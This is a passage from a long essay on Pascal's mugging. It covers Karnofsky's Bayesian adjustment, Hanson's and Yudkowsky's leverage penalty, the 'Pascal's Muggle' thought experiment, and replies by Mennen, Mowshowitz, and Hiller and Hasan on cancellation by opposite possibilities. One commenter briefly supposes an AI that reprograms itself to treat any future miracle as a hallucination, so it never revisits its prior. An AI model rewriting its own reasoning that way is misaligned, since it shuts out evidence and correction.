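Using the total promised somewhat weakens the second option, but the objection behind the third applies to any function that Pascal picks in order to keep his wallet. Hiller and Hasan avoid the problem differently, by setting equal and opposite possibilities against the mugger's promise. Someone who wants to keep payoff-sensitive credences needs a reason for them that is unrelated to muggers. The economist Robin Hanson's suggestion that few people can be in a position to affect so many others would be one such reason, and experience is another.

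### Learning from what actions usually achieve

Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities, takes the second approach in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He begins with the example that a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars is a better choice than one with three reviews averaging 5 stars. The website BeerAdvocate accounts for the number of reviews by adding ten imaginary ones to every beer, each with the site's average score of 3.66. A beer with a single five-star review therefore gets 3.78, and a beer with a hundred five-star reviews gets 4.88.

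Karnofsky treats a claim about an action's value like a review. Suppose experience has taught you that the values of your possible actions follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Somebody now tells you that an action is worth X, but the estimate is so rough that the true value could easily be 0 or 2X. Karnofsky represents this uncertainty as a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of X.

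Bayes' rule then gives a weighted average of the prior mean and the estimate. Each weight is 1 divided by the variance (the square of the standard deviation), so the prior has a weight of 1 and the estimate has a weight of 1/X²:

(1 × 0 + (1/X²) × X) / (1 + 1/X²) = X / (X² + 1)

The table compares this with the reasoning Karnofsky opposes, which allows a 99.99% chance that the claim is worthless but takes it literally for the remaining 0.01%.

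| Claimed value, X | 0.01% of the claim | Adjusted value, X/(X² + 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.099 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10^6 | 100 | 10^-6 |
| 10^18 | 10^14 | 10^-18 |

Above X = 1, the more someone claims, the less the action is worth. Karnofsky finds this intuitive. He thinks a threat to harm one person unless you hand over $10 should carry more weight than a threat to harm 100 people, which should carry more weight than a threat to harm 3^^^3. A 99.99% allowance for error, though it sounds cautious, stays the same however extravagant the claim becomes.

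Two assumptions produce this result. The first is that the estimate is very weak evidence. When the error is as large as the estimate, a claim of X is only about 1.65 times as probable if the true value is X as if it is 0. The second is that the prior follows a bell curve, which has extremely thin tails. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* calculates that the prior density ten standard deviations from the mean is about 10^-22 of the density at the centre. Such a prior nearly rules out the mugger's claim before he makes it.

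The bell curve does not fit what is known about charities. The same essay quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who notes that vaccinations in poor countries can save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical spending on saving lives in rich ones. Under a normal distribution, the chance of a charity being even seven standard deviations above the median is one in hundreds of billions. In the comments on Karnofsky's post, the philosopher Toby Ord agreed that you should adjust estimates towards the average, as you would expect someone who scored 150 on one IQ test to score lower on the next. But he denied that a normal distribution, or a log-normal one (where the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve), was right for the mugger.

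A power law has fatter tails. In an example from *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, the chance of a value above X is (10/X)^1.5, so the prior probability is one in 1,000 for values above 1,000 and one in a million for values above 100,000. If Pascal applied this distribution to the number of happy days he would receive and gave the mugger's word no weight, his credence in 10^18 days or more would be about 3 × 10^-26. The offer would be worth about 3 × 10^-8 utils, and he would refuse. With an exponent of 0.5, his credence would be about 3 × 10^-9, the offer would be worth about three billion utils, and he would pay. The threshold is an exponent of 1, where the probability falls exactly as fast as the reward rises.

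Karnofsky accepts that this is the crucial question. He thinks his conclusions hold for any reasonable prior in which the probability of an impact of at least X falls faster than X rises, and that any other prior has strange and problematic implications. He therefore no longer assumes a bell curve, but he still needs the c/x condition. A complexity prior doesn't meet that condition, as the googolplex example showed.

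Pascal can't easily tell from experience which tail is correct, because everything he has done lies near the middle of the curve. If you have seen a million white swans in the northern hemisphere, you may doubt that the first swan you see in the southern hemisphere will be another colour, but you aren't justified in putting the odds against it at a million to one. Karnofsky's argument gives Pascal a good reason to distrust extravagant estimates, but not to distrust them in proportion to their size all the way up to 3^^^^3.

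### Believing what it is convenient to believe

If neither logic nor experience requires Pascal's credence to fall so fast, he may be lowering it because doing so lets him refuse the mugger. Critics call this response dogmatic because it starts with the decision and fits the belief to it, when beliefs are usually formed from evidence first. Karnofsky acknowledges something similar in his own reasoning. He trusts his intuitions more than his formal framework, and would probably still reject expected-value estimates like the mugger's if the framework turned out to be flawed.

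The reversal has an odd result when two people want different things. Suppose Arnauld is also in the alley and has the same evidence as Pascal, but places no value on living more than a thousand years. He can give the promise of 10^18 days a credence of 10^-16 and still refuse, while Pascal can refuse only if his credence is below 10^-18. They would have to disagree about whether a stranger has magic powers just because Pascal values the extra days and Arnauld doesn't.

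Defenders can reply that beliefs and values have to fit together. A commenter on *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* considers vulnerability to the mugging so serious a flaw that any credences and utilities that allow it are incompatible with each other. The comparison with Occam's razor makes this less arbitrary than it sounds. Nobody can use the past success of simple hypotheses to justify preferring them without assuming that the past is a guide to the future. We prefer them because we couldn't learn anything otherwise. Perhaps we may also let our credences depend on the payoff, because otherwise the remotest possibilities would determine every choice and we couldn't make decisions.

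On this view, extreme disbelief also has little downside. Pascal can still vote, buy insurance and take any long shot for which he has decent evidence. He gives up only gambles with no better support than the possibility that they might pay off. If he is wrong about the mugger, he will miss 10^18 happy days, but few people worry about that possibility.

How much Pascal gives up by doubting large promises depends on what evidence could change his mind. Another commenter proposes an "Anti-Mugging Axiom", which sets an upper limit, in any given state of knowledge, on the product of an event's probability and its utility. The limit can rise as knowledge grows, so the mugger could still convince Pascal with proof. But a reply points out that if the limit equalled the value of 20 happy years, muggers could keep taking Pascal's money until he was close to starving. Making the limit the same for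 every state of knowledge would be worse, because some goods would then be so great that he could never come to believe in them, even if they were real.

*Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* offers a way to test how low your prior is. It uses an imaginary coin that always lands heads if astronomically large stakes are real and we can do something about them, but is otherwise fair. If 50 heads in a row would persuade you, your prior can't be far below 2^-50, or about 10^-15. A real run of 50 heads would make most people suspect a trick coin, so intuitions about the imaginary one may not be reliable. Still, someone whose prior for stakes of a googolplex lives was one in a googolplex would need more than 10^100 heads to take the possibility seriously, which is more than anyone could watch in a lifetime.

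The problem is worse for the claim that the mugger can and will deliver any finite amount, because its credence has to be zero and no run of heads can raise it. One participant in the discussion accepts this and concludes that the mugging refutes the common rule that it is never reasonable to give something possible a probability of zero. A defender could do the same and still be better off than someone who has to pay every stranger with a good story. But the comparison with Occam's razor also requires that we couldn't make decisions otherwise, and de Blanc's result leaves another way to make them. If Pascal limited his utility, his expected utilities would all be defined, and he could believe whatever the evidence suggested about the man in black.

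## Is it improbable that one person could affect so many?

If Pascal's credence has to fall in proportion to the promise, he needs a reason that doesn't depend on muggers. In the comments on Yudkowsky's 2007 post, Robin Hanson suggested assuming that states of the world in which many people get hurt are mostly unrelated to what any random person claims to be able to bring about. He thought this more promising than giving all such states a low prior, as some readers wanted to do.

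Yudkowsky first saw this as another arbitrary penalty on large numbers. He changed his mind when another commenter said the claim was easy to prove. If 3^^^^3 people exist, they can't all have sole control over whether the others live. So anyone who seems to have such control should divide the probability that he really has it by the number of people whose lives he would control. Yudkowsky later called this a leverage penalty.

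### Counting the people in charge

*Pascal's Muggle* makes the argument more exact by allowing for shared responsibility. Suppose up to ten people can count as solely responsible for a decision, and up to ten decisions can settle how somebody's life goes. Each person then has at most 100 others who decide their fate. In a population of N, that makes at most 100N pairs of a decider and someone whose fate they decide. Anybody who decides the fate of X people accounts for X of these pairs, so at most 100N/X people can be in that position. A person picked at random therefore has at most a 100/X chance of being one of them.

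The factor of 100 hardly matters here, so the chance can be treated as 1/X. A 1/X chance of saving X lives is worth one life on average. If the mugger promises ten times as many lives, the chance is a tenth as large and the average is still one, so he gains nothing by naming a bigger number. Dividing the promise among 2^x silent helpers, as the mugger's Boss did, doesn't help him either, because the penalty counts everyone the payment would affect.

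This is the rate of decline Pascal needed to keep his wallet, but now it comes from counting. The same reasoning applies without a mugger. If you know that somebody won a lottery with a billion tickets, you should still put your own chance of having won at one in a billion.

### A hole in the sky

Yudkowsky's title refers to the Harry Potter books, in which a Muggle is a person without magic. His Muggle meets a mugger who claims to be a Matrix Lord, someone who runs our world as a computer simulation. The mugger offers to save a googolplex lives for five dollars. The Muggle refuses because he thinks the chance that he could do so much good is about one in a googolplex.

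The mugger's clothes turn into black robes with tiny galaxies in them. A gap edged with blue fire opens in the sky, and people in the next street start to scream. In the gap, the mugger's image sits at a console with a green button that will save the googolplex lives. The Muggle still refuses to pay. He will believe that the man is a Matrix Lord, but not that his own five dollars will save a googolplex people. At a million bits per second, the evidence needed to overcome his prior would take about 10^87 years to arrive. Long before then, it would be more probable that his neurons had rearranged themselves by chance and produced the whole experience.

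A few days later, a colleague at his physics institute brings him simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the telescope data. He works out that, if they are true, our descendants could use dark energy to run computations and create about a googolplex people. Anyone alive today who helped to destroy civilisation would prevent those lives. He rejects the equations because they imply that people on Earth can affect a googolplex others.

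She asks whether her own actions might make no difference to that future. He doubts it, because only about a hundred billion people have ever lived, so her share of the influence can hardly be less than one part in ten trillion. Dividing a googolplex by ten trillion subtracts only 13 from its exponent, which is a googol. A rule for forming beliefs that rejects good physics because of what it would allow our descendants to do is much harder to defend than refusing a wizard.

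### How much evidence is within reach?

Yudkowsky thinks that the penalty causes no such trouble in a universe of the size ours appears to be. He supposes that the galaxies within our reach could one day support 10^80 centuries of life, a very rough figure that he borrows from the number of atoms. The hundred billion (10^11) humans who have lived so far would share responsibility for all of it. If each unit of future life can have its fate decided on ten occasions, the prior probability of being in that group is

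10^11 × 10 / 10^80 = 10^-68

Overcoming the low prior probability of being someone on Earth in our era takes experiences that are 10^68 times more probable for such a person than for someone else, which is about 226 bits of evidence. Your eyes send your brain something like a million bits every second, so you can get that much. If just 10^11 of the 10^80 centuries of life contain a view like the one from your chair, looking around the room gives you enough evidence.

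Most of the improbability comes from being an early human at all. Suppose you think you may be one of 10,000 people whose work determines whether those future lives exist. That divides the probability by another ten million, which takes only 23 more bits of evidence to overcome. The penalty only requires your experiences to be as rare as the influence you think you have, so Yudkowsky denies that it demands modesty.

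No experience could be strong enough evidence to overcome a prior of 1/3^^^3. If every bit from the senses has at least a one in a trillion chance of being wrong, no single bit can favour a hypothesis by more than about a trillion to one. A century at a million bits per second comes to roughly 3 × 10^15 bits, so a lifetime of evidence can't favour a hypothesis by more than about 10^(4 × 10^16) to one. Yudkowsky allows a much higher limit of 10^(10^26) to one, but even that is far smaller than a googolplex, which is itself far smaller than 3^^^3.

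He finds this appropriate because, in a universe with 3^^^3 people, enormous numbers of them would hallucinate a hole in the sky by chance, and almost everyone who believed they could save 3^^^3 others would be wrong. One commenter points out that probability theory lets you assign a prior of 1/3^^^3 to seeing the hole, and seeing it would then be enough evidence. But you would have to be that sure beforehand that you would never hallucinate one.

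### Paying without believing

The Muggle has overlooked that the hole in the sky makes the mugger's claim much more probable than it was, though still not probable. Suppose that when he woke up that morning, he would have given less than one chance in a billion to seeing such a hole, and that he would fully expect to see one if the mugger were telling the truth. By Bayes' rule, his credence in the claim should rise by a factor of at least a billion.

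| Lives promised | Credence before | Credence after | Expected lives before | Expected lives after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 10^-18 | 10^-9 | 1 | a billion |
| A googolplex | 1/googolplex | 10^9/googolplex | 1 | a billion |
| 3^^^3 | 1/3^^^3 | 10^9/3^^^3 | 1 | a billion |

Saving a billion lives is worth five dollars, so he pays. He would also pay if the offer were 3^^^4 lives, since his decision now depends on the quality of the evidence and not on the size of the number. This is far more sensible than ignoring the hole. But as he hands over the money, he still maintains that the mugger is almost certainly lying, with odds too long to write out in full. Yudkowsky admits that the reasoning seems too clever to him and makes him nervous.

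In a December 2017 essay against the leverage penalty, Alex Mennen uses a side bet to make the oddity clearer. After opening the sky, the mugger says that if he is telling the truth about the lives, another surprising claim is also true. Later a third person offers you a bet on that claim at very long odds. Most people would think they had learned something and might risk a few dollars. The Muggle can't, because the tip is useful to him only if the mugger was honest, and he still gives that a probability of about 10^9/3^^^3. He ignores the mugger's word when ten dollars depend on it, even though he acts on it when 3^^^3 lives do. Mennen concludes that anyone who would take the bet doesn't really have the credence that the penalty prescribes.

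The "before" column of the table also has a problem. One expected life for five dollars is already a good price, and the mugger hasn't shown anyone anything yet. The penalty stops the size of the promise from mattering, but it doesn't provide a reason to refuse. Yudkowsky imagines a customer who haggles. She asks for 3^^^3/500 lives for a penny, calculates that the probability of this is 500/3^^^3, and pays the penny for one expected life.

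For this reason Yudkowsky combines it with the complexity penalty. If the mugger's story takes 100 bits to state, its probability falls by another factor of 2^100, and the offer is worth about 10^-30 of a life. If the sky then opens, evidence of a billion to one supplies only 30 bits, which would raise the value of the offer to less than 10^-21 of a life. The mugger would need about 70 more bits before the offer was worth a whole life. A person could still take in that much evidence, and the amount needed doesn't depend on the number the mugger names.

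Both penalties are also needed for the expected number of lives saved to converge. With the leverage penalty alone, a 1/N chance of saving N lives adds one expected life to the total for every N, and there are infinitely many values of N. With both penalties, each story adds only about 2^-length, so the total stays finite and, as with the speed prior, de Blanc's theorem doesn't apply.

In effect, the combined penalty divides each universe's weight among the things in it. Yudkowsky asked whether any single reality could match both penalties, and described a multiverse in which every program runs somewhere. Each universe gets an amount of existence that depends on the length of its program, and its parts share that amount. He calls this existence "magical reality fluid", a deliberately silly name to remind himself that he doesn't understand it. He meant the multiverse to show that the two penalties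 are consistent, and he doesn't claim that we live in one like it.

### Rethinking the prior

Yudkowsky says he would react differently from the Muggle. Before the sky opened, he would refuse, accepting that this commits him to a probability of around 1/3^^^3. Afterwards, he would conclude that he had been wrong to assign such a low probability. He would listen carefully to what the mugger said about estimating probabilities, give him the five dollars, and ask if he could pay another twenty for further requests.

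His general rule is that you should never end up with both a prior of 10^-100 for something you had thought of in advance and evidence of 10^10 to one that it has happened. Bayes' rule would then give a probability of 10^-90, but he would instead suspect that the evidence is weaker than it looks or that the prior was a mistake.

The mugger in Yudkowsky's dialogue argues that if a hole in the sky would change Yudkowsky's mind, he can imagine the hole now and work backwards to a probability for the offer far above 1/3^^^3. Yudkowsky refuses and admits that this is logically incoherent, but defends it as a result of limited computing power. You might give a theorem a 50% chance of being true, then be shown a lemma that plainly implies it and give the lemma and the theorem together 90%. A perfect reasoner could never do that, but people do it all the time because they can't see every consequence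 of their axioms. Similarly, he says, only real evidence can make him revise his prior, not a request to imagine some.

Mennen replies that the comparison supports the mugger, because you can think of the lemma without waiting for it to appear in the sky. Suppose you would give the mugger one chance in 1,000 after seeing the hole, and you have about one chance in 10^12 of ever seeing it. Your credence today must then be at least 10^-3 × 10^-12, or 10^-15. A person has enough computing power to do this multiplication. At that credence, an offer of 3^^^3 lives is worth far more than five dollars.

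Yudkowsky's other defence is that most hypotheses must be very improbable, because their probabilities can't add up to more than 1. But a person can't consider anything like 10^(10^26) separate hypotheses in a lifetime, so this limit never requires any of them to have a probability as low as 1/3^^^3.

A commenter on *Pascal’s Muggle* raises a difficulty for an AI built along these lines. Before it sees any miracles, the AI assigns an infinitesimal probability to a real miracle and a non-negligible one to a sensor malfunction. Given those probabilities, it should reprogram itself now to treat any future hole in the sky as a hallucination, and so it would never reconsider its prior.

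Mennen seems right about this. Your disposition to change your mind is part of what you believe now, so although Yudkowsky's reaction is attractive, anyone who would react that way never had a credence as low as 1/3^^^3.

### Happy days, pigs and paperclips

Hanson's argument is about power over other people, but Bostrom's mugger offers the happy days to Pascal himself. Nobody else's fate depends on whether Pascal hands over his wallet, so there is no large group of powerless people he might have belonged to instead. One commenter imagines a man on television who says he speaks for the Dark Lords of the Matrix and promises a vast number of happy years to everyone who sends him five dollars. If a million viewers could earn the reward, being one of them is not especially improbable.

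Yudkowsky answers that one can count causal nodes, the points in the network of causes and effects that makes up a universe, instead of people. Each moment of a long life takes up some nodes, and only a few nodes can control so many others. For Bostrom's Pascal, the evening in the alley would be one day in a life of more than 10^18 days. His chance of being on the day that decides all the others would be about 10^-18, which reduces the expected value of the promise to about one happy day, even before he considers whether the man is honest.

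It is less clear that moments in one life work like tickets in a lottery. Another commenter doubts it, because a person remembers his earlier moments but not his later ones. Pascal knows that he hasn't lived through the happy days yet. If he is ever going to, he must first live through an evening before they begin.

According to a comment on *tactics against antipascal mugging*, the mugger can also avoid the penalty by threatening to make a single person suffer with an intensity of 3^^^3, instead of threatening many people. The node-counter has to reply that such suffering would need a correspondingly enormous brain. That may be true, but the defence then depends on a theory of how much machinery an experience requires.

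A reader of the 2007 post suggested that the mugger could threaten to build a factory farm outside our world with 3^^^^^3 pigs in it. If you could never have been a pig, it isn't surprising that you aren't one, so the penalty disappears. Yudkowsky replied that his brain had exploded. The penalty also disappears for an AI that values only paperclips and is offered 3^^^^3 of them, since paperclips don't make decisions.

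Counting nodes covers the pigs and the paperclips, but it weakens the original argument. It was plausible that a person should think of herself as a random member of the population, because every other member could have asked the same question. Nearly all of the nodes are paperclips, which can't ask it, so it is much less plausible that she should think of herself as a random node.

Bystanders who overhear the offer in the alley have no power over the 3^^^3 lives, so perhaps they can believe the mugger while the victim can't. They would then disagree with the victim about the odds by a factor of 3^^^3, despite seeing the same evidence. One commenter wonders whether some bystanders would try to help and the others would hold them back, because anyone who joins in becomes vastly less likely to succeed. The usual reply is that the penalty applies to places as well as people. If there is only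 one such alley among 3^^^3 people, and 20 bystanders in it, being a bystander is almost as improbable as being the victim. This reply works for an alley, but if the mugger made his offer on a broadcast that all 3^^^3 people could watch, the penalty would give only the victim a reason to doubt him.

The counting argument also covers only decisive influence. In another commenter's example, a Matrix Lord runs civilisations one after another and approaches a few people in each. Anyone who pays five dollars spares one person in each of the next googolplex civilisations a speck of dust in the eye. Perhaps one person in a billion gets the offer, which isn't rare, yet each of them affects a googolplex others. But late in the series, every civilisation would receive a speck for each refusal in the previous googolplex civilisations, which comes to at least a googolplex specks if everybody refuses.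 If there is a limit to how much can happen to any one person, there is also a limit to how much influence the average person can have, whether through large effects or small ones.

### Does your position count against the mugger's universe?

Another reader in 2007 suggested a better reply for the mugger to use. The mugger promises to tell all 3^^^^3 of his victims that they are victims. You know you aren't one of them, so if his story is true, you must be the person who decides. The reader adds that Solomonoff induction gives this story a decent prior too.

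Yudkowsky had already said that this wouldn't help. Even if the victims know they are victims, nearly everyone in the mugger's universe is one, so it would be an astonishing coincidence not to be. In an ordinary universe it would be unsurprising, so the fact that you aren't a victim counts against the mugger's story by a factor of 3^^^^3.

But the reader points out that anyone who argues like this also has to accept the physicist Brandon Carter's doomsday argument. According to that argument, it would be a remarkable coincidence for you to be among the first hundred billion people if humanity had an enormous future, but not if it died out soon. Your early place in history is therefore evidence that humanity will die out soon.

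This undermines the calculation with 226 bits. You can see from the room around you that you are on Earth and not somewhere in the far future, but you can't see whether there will be a far future, because people on an Earth that was about to perish would see the same room. If being early counts against a large future, it does so by a factor of about 10^69, and nothing you see in the room can offset that. If it doesn't count, the 226 bits aren't a problem, but then you also can't treat the fact that you aren't one of the mugger's victims as evidence against his claim.

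A later exchange on *Pascal's Muggle* shows the same conflict. A commenter describes a universe in which an exotic computer simulates vast numbers of happy beings, each of whom sees a label saying that it is in a simulation. Yudkowsky says that seeing no label is evidence with a vast likelihood ratio, enough to overcome the improbability of being outside the computer. He treats the view from the room on Earth the same way. But a mugger can just as easily promise to label the people he says he will save.

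One could try to cancel the doomsday argument by giving universes extra prior weight in proportion to their populations, on the ground that you were more likely to exist in a populous one. But the mugger's universe would get the same extra weight, which would also cancel the leverage penalty. To keep the penalty without making a large future for humanity improbable, Hanson's defenders need a principle that treats the two cases differently.

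### Refusing first and paying later

Another of Mennen's arguments avoids the question of where you are. Suppose there are 3^^^3 exact copies of you. A Matrix Lord in disguise will approach just one of them, and he will kill all the rest if that copy won't give him five dollars. Because the copies think alike, you can ask which policy would be best for all of them to adopt before any of them knows who will meet him. A policy of paying saves 3^^^3 lives for five dollars. This is true however unlikely any one copy is to be approached, so the leverage penalty doesn't apply.

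Critics answered that a universe with 3^^^3 copies and only ordinary liars is much more probable, and that a policy of paying would cost the copies in that universe an astronomical number of dollars. Mennen responded with a bigger universe of (3^^^3)^2 copies, in which 3^^^3 of them meet real Matrix Lords. The critics can match it with an equally big universe full of liars, and the exchange can continue forever. Mennen compares this to the sum 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …, which comes to 0 or 1 depending on how you group the terms. He no longer thinks that someone who values every life equally should pay. Such a person's expected utilities don't converge, so they can't be used to choose between paying and refusing.

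Zvi Mowshowitz wrote *Pascal's Muggle Pays* (2017) in response to Mennen's essay. Like Yudkowsky, he would refuse at first and pay once the sky had opened, but he doesn't claim to have a tiny credence at either point. He thinks the chance that the man is a Matrix Lord is far above five in a googolplex from the beginning. He would refuse at first because a mugger who offers only a story can profit from lying, and so can anyone who copies him. He would pay later because someone who can tear open the sky has easier ways to get five dollars, and so has little reason to lie for it.

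Mowshowitz calls the leverage penalty "a crude hack". He says people took the utilities as given, so they had to lower the probabilities to avoid paying the mugger. He would instead adopt a policy of not rewarding anyone for naming a larger number, and would properly apply Bayes' rule, which often does count heavily against claims of great influence.

A commenter objects that these reasons all concern the real world, where the worst that can happen is that many people lose money to liars. Without a leverage penalty, even a tiny chance that the mugger is honest outweighs those losses. Mowshowitz replies that his policy also affects people who reason like him in other worlds, including the Matrix Lords' own. But he adds that before anyone makes him such an offer, he gives a genuine one a probability about as low as the penalty requires, and that he lets this probability jump when he hears the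 offer. This is close to the incoherence that Yudkowsky admitted to, and Mennen's multiplication also counts against it.

In a comment on *Pascal's Muggle*, Hanson agreed that a leverage factor seemed to deal with the basic problem, though he expected people to come up with new scenarios that would upset the solution. Yudkowsky first called the question "semi-open". A reader objected that, even if the proposal were correct, nobody yet had arguments strong enough to justify building it into an AI. Yudkowsky agreed and changed the wording to "wide-open".

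## Do opposite possibilities cancel the promise?

Payoff-sensitive credences and the leverage penalty are both attempts to make Pascal's credence in the promise small enough for him to refuse. He could instead leave it at 10^-16 and ask what might happen if he refused. Bostrom's mugger valued refusal at zero, but if a miracle could follow payment, one could also follow refusal. Someone else with magic powers, a counter-mugger, might be watching the alley, ready to grant 10^18 happy days to anyone who keeps his wallet. The mugger himself might also reward Pascal only for refusing. If these possibilities are together as probable as the promise, they add as much to the value of refusing as the promise adds to the value of paying. The only remaining difference is the loss of the wallet, so Pascal keeps it.

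Several readers of Yudkowsky's 2007 post gave this answer, called cancellation. One pointed out that typing QWERTYUIOP could conceivably cause vast suffering outside our simulation. Typing it could just as easily prevent such suffering, so nobody hesitates.

The argument comes from the many-gods reply to Pascal's Wager, in which rival gods also offer infinite rewards, so the options tie. One of these gods could be a "Professor God" who lets only atheists into heaven.

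### How exact must the balance be?

Yudkowsky accepts this reply to the Wager but not to the mugger, because finite stakes cancel only if the probabilities match almost exactly. If q is the chance of receiving the same reward after refusing, the condition for paying changes from p × u > c to

(p − q) × u > c

The promised reward is 10^18 days and the wallet is worth one day, so Pascal will pay if the probability of a reward for paying, p, exceeds the probability of a reward for refusing, q, by more than 10^-18. Since p is 10^-16, q has to be at least 99% of p for him to keep the wallet. If q were only half of p, the possible rewards would add 100 expected utils to paying and 50 to refusing, and paying would still be better by 49 utils after the loss of the wallet.

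The mugger can also demand a closer match by raising his offer.

| Days promised | Largest difference that allows refusal | As a share of p = 10^-16 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 10^-18 | 1 part in 100 |
| 10^20 | 10^-20 | 1 part in 10,000 |
| 10^30 | 10^-30 | 1 part in 100 trillion |
| A googolplex | 1/googolplex | 1 part in 10^(googol − 16) |

The physicist with the dark energy equations in *Pascal's Muggle* wonders whether the effects of everything she does might balance to about the googolth decimal place. Opposite possibilities would have to balance that closely to cancel an offer of a googolplex days.

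One reader argued that the two hypotheses balance exactly because the reversed one is as complex as the original and has the same evidence behind it. Yudkowsky answered that the two are different scenarios, and asked what would happen if an AI calculated their probabilities without wanting them to cancel. Under a complexity prior, a reversed story that took one more bit to state would be half as probable, enough to produce the surplus of 49 utils.

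An imbalance in the other direction would be no better. Suppose that q were 2 × 10^-16, because powerful beings like to reward people who turn muggers down. Refusing an offer of 10^18 days would then be worth 200 utils, and Pascal should give up a hundred happy days to find a mugger he could refuse. Cancellation has to remove the remote possibilities from the decision, because if they merely favoured refusal, they would still determine what Pascal does.

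### Many muggers in the alley

Hiller and Hasan think the balance does hold. In their dialogue, Pascal's appeal to probability functions has failed and he is reaching for his wallet when a Stranger asks how anyone can be sure that the mugger's companions are on the mugger's side. One of them might reward Pascal with 1,000 quadrillion happy days for refusing. The mugger calls this outlandish, but he has been insisting that Pascal give every possible event some credence above zero. When asked for the probabilities of all the other offers Pascal might receive after refusing, the mugger complains that there are too many to think of.

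Hiller and Hasan argue that the mugger exploits salience. They call a possibility salient once someone has included it in a calculation, individually or as part of a long series. The mugger's offer leads Pascal to include a remote benefit of paying but not the corresponding benefits of refusing. Once he notices the benefits of refusing, he can ignore the remote benefits of both choices.

To justify this, Pascal first suggests that every story that breaks the laws of nature has about the same minimum probability. The Stranger rejects this because two independent miracles must be less probable together than either is alone. For the outcomes to cancel, each remote outcome of paying must instead have a partner among the remote outcomes of refusing, with the same probability and the same reward. For example, the wallet might grow wings and fly into the mugger's sink if Pascal hands it over, or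 into Pascal's own sink if he keeps it, and for all anyone can tell, the two are equally likely.

Partners must share both a probability and a reward, because if they only had to match in expected value, the result would depend on how the outcomes were paired. Suppose that each act had an endless series of remote outcomes, each half as probable as the one before but twice as good, so that every outcome added 1 util. Pairing the first outcome of paying with the first outcome of refusing, the second with the second, and so on gives a tie. But if the first outcome of refusing were paired with the second outcome of paying, the second with the third, and so on, every outcome of refusing would still have a partner, and paying would have 1 util left over. Starting from the 101st outcome of paying would put paying 100 utils ahead. Requiring partners to have the same probability prevents this, because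 only finitely many mutually exclusive outcomes can share the same probability.

The Stranger also claims that the remote outcomes on each side have the same total expected value. De Blanc's theorem implies that these totals don't exist if utility is unbounded, so Pascal can't rely on that claim and needs the outcomes to cancel in individual pairs.

Hiller and Hasan don't want Pascal to ignore small probabilities in general. Driving a car emits greenhouse gases, which have a slight chance of making the world worse and a smaller chance of making it better. Because harm is more likely than benefit, the two possibilities don't cancel, and Pascal has a reason not to drive frivolously.

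The mugger tries to show that their method would dismiss ordinary dangers too. He might knock Pascal out ten seconds and one quadrillionth of a second from now, or ten seconds and two quadrillionths, and each possibility is extremely unlikely. Pascal replies that together they make a serious risk, but the mugger objects that Pascal should be able to assess each one separately. The Stranger has a better answer, that stepping back makes every one of these blows less likely. It makes no matching set of blows more likely, so nothing cancels them.

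This seems right about the attacker and the car, because Pascal knows that distance makes a punch harder to land and that exhaust fumes warm the climate. He has no such knowledge about miracles, but the mugger has told him that one will follow if he pays. The Stranger concedes that if the two sides didn't match, Pascal should perhaps accept the offer. The solution therefore fails if the mugger's word is even slight evidence for his claim.

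### What is the mugger's word worth?

A reader of Yudkowsky's post asked why refusing the mugger should make the deaths more likely. Someone answered that the mugger had said so, and that people keep their word more often than chance. Others objected that this is true of humans, which the mugger claims not to be, and that he has an obvious motive to lie.

Both objections weaken the evidence, but the opposite possibilities cancel only if the mugger's offer provides almost no evidence at all. He would have to be just as likely to make it whether he meant to reward refusal or payment. One commenter suggested that his statement might be weak enough evidence to greatly weaken the problem, but Yudkowsky replied that nothing could possibly be that weak.

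Another reader imagined a mugger who had threatened him before over minor things and had always kept his word. Someone replied that a brain disease causing compulsive lying would be a far more likely explanation of the new threat than reality-breaking powers. It surely would be, but the mugger's record could still make the remaining probability slightly favour paying.

Hiller and Hasan argue that the offer counts against the mugger. By Bayes' rule, Pascal should multiply the odds that the man has superpowers by the likelihood ratio

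P(offer | powers) / P(offer | no powers)

They think this ratio is far below 1, because someone who could hand out quadrillions of happy days would be unlikely to want a wallet. If the ratio were 1 in 1,000, Pascal's credence in the powers would fall from 10^-15 to 10^-18.

The ratio is harder to estimate than this suggests. Many ordinary people want wallets, but hardly any try to get one by claiming to come from the Seventh Dimension. If one ordinary stranger in ten million would do so, the mugger's offer is evidence against his having powers only if fewer than one Operator in ten million would make it. Nobody knows what Operators are like. The mugger in *Pascal's Muggle* has a motive unrelated to money, since he wants to show a video of the encounter at a decision theory conference.

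Even a ratio far below 1 doesn't settle whether to pay. Doubting the man's powers lowers both the chance that he will reward payment and the chance that he will reward refusal. On Bostrom's figures, someone with the powers has a 10% chance of keeping his word. Suppose he also has a 5% chance of doing the reverse.

| | If the offer is neutral evidence | If it counts 1,000 to 1 against the powers |
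|---|---|---|
| Credence in the powers | 10^-15 | 10^-18 |
| Chance of reward for paying | 10^-16 | 10^-19 |
| Chance of reward for refusing | 5 × 10^-17 | 5 × 10^-20 |
| Difference | 5 × 10^-17 | 5 × 10^-20 |
| Promise needed to justify paying | over 2 × 10^16 days | over 2 × 10^19 days |

The offer of 10^18 days is no longer good enough, but the difference still favours paying, so the mugger only has to promise more.

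If the reward for refusing came from somebody else, evidence against this man's powers would lower p but not q. Hiller and Hasan's Stranger seems to have this in mind when he says that people are just as likely to get bliss from going about their ordinary business. But an unseen benefactor might equally reward Pascal for paying, perhaps because he admires generosity. If Pascal knows nothing about the tastes of unseen benefactors, their possible rewards for paying and for refusing cancel out. The man's own offer remains uncancelled, because he has told Pascal which choice will bring the reward.

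The mugger's offer would make paying worse than refusing only if it made a reward for refusing more likely than a reward for paying. This could happen if, as some commenters suggest, most beings with such powers who ask for wallets are testing people for gullibility. That is a guess, and if Pascal believed it, he would have the same reason as before to go looking for muggers.

### The reversal test

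In the Effective Altruism Forum post *Does this solve Pascal's Muggings?*, Sanjay turns cancellation into a rule of thumb. If the reasoning for an action seems to support an incompatible action equally well, he treats that reasoning as a Pascal's mugging and ignores it. He calls this the reversal or inconsistency test. The argument of Bostrom's mugger fails the test because an "anti-mugger" might be planning to grant Pascal 100 quadrillion utils for refusing.

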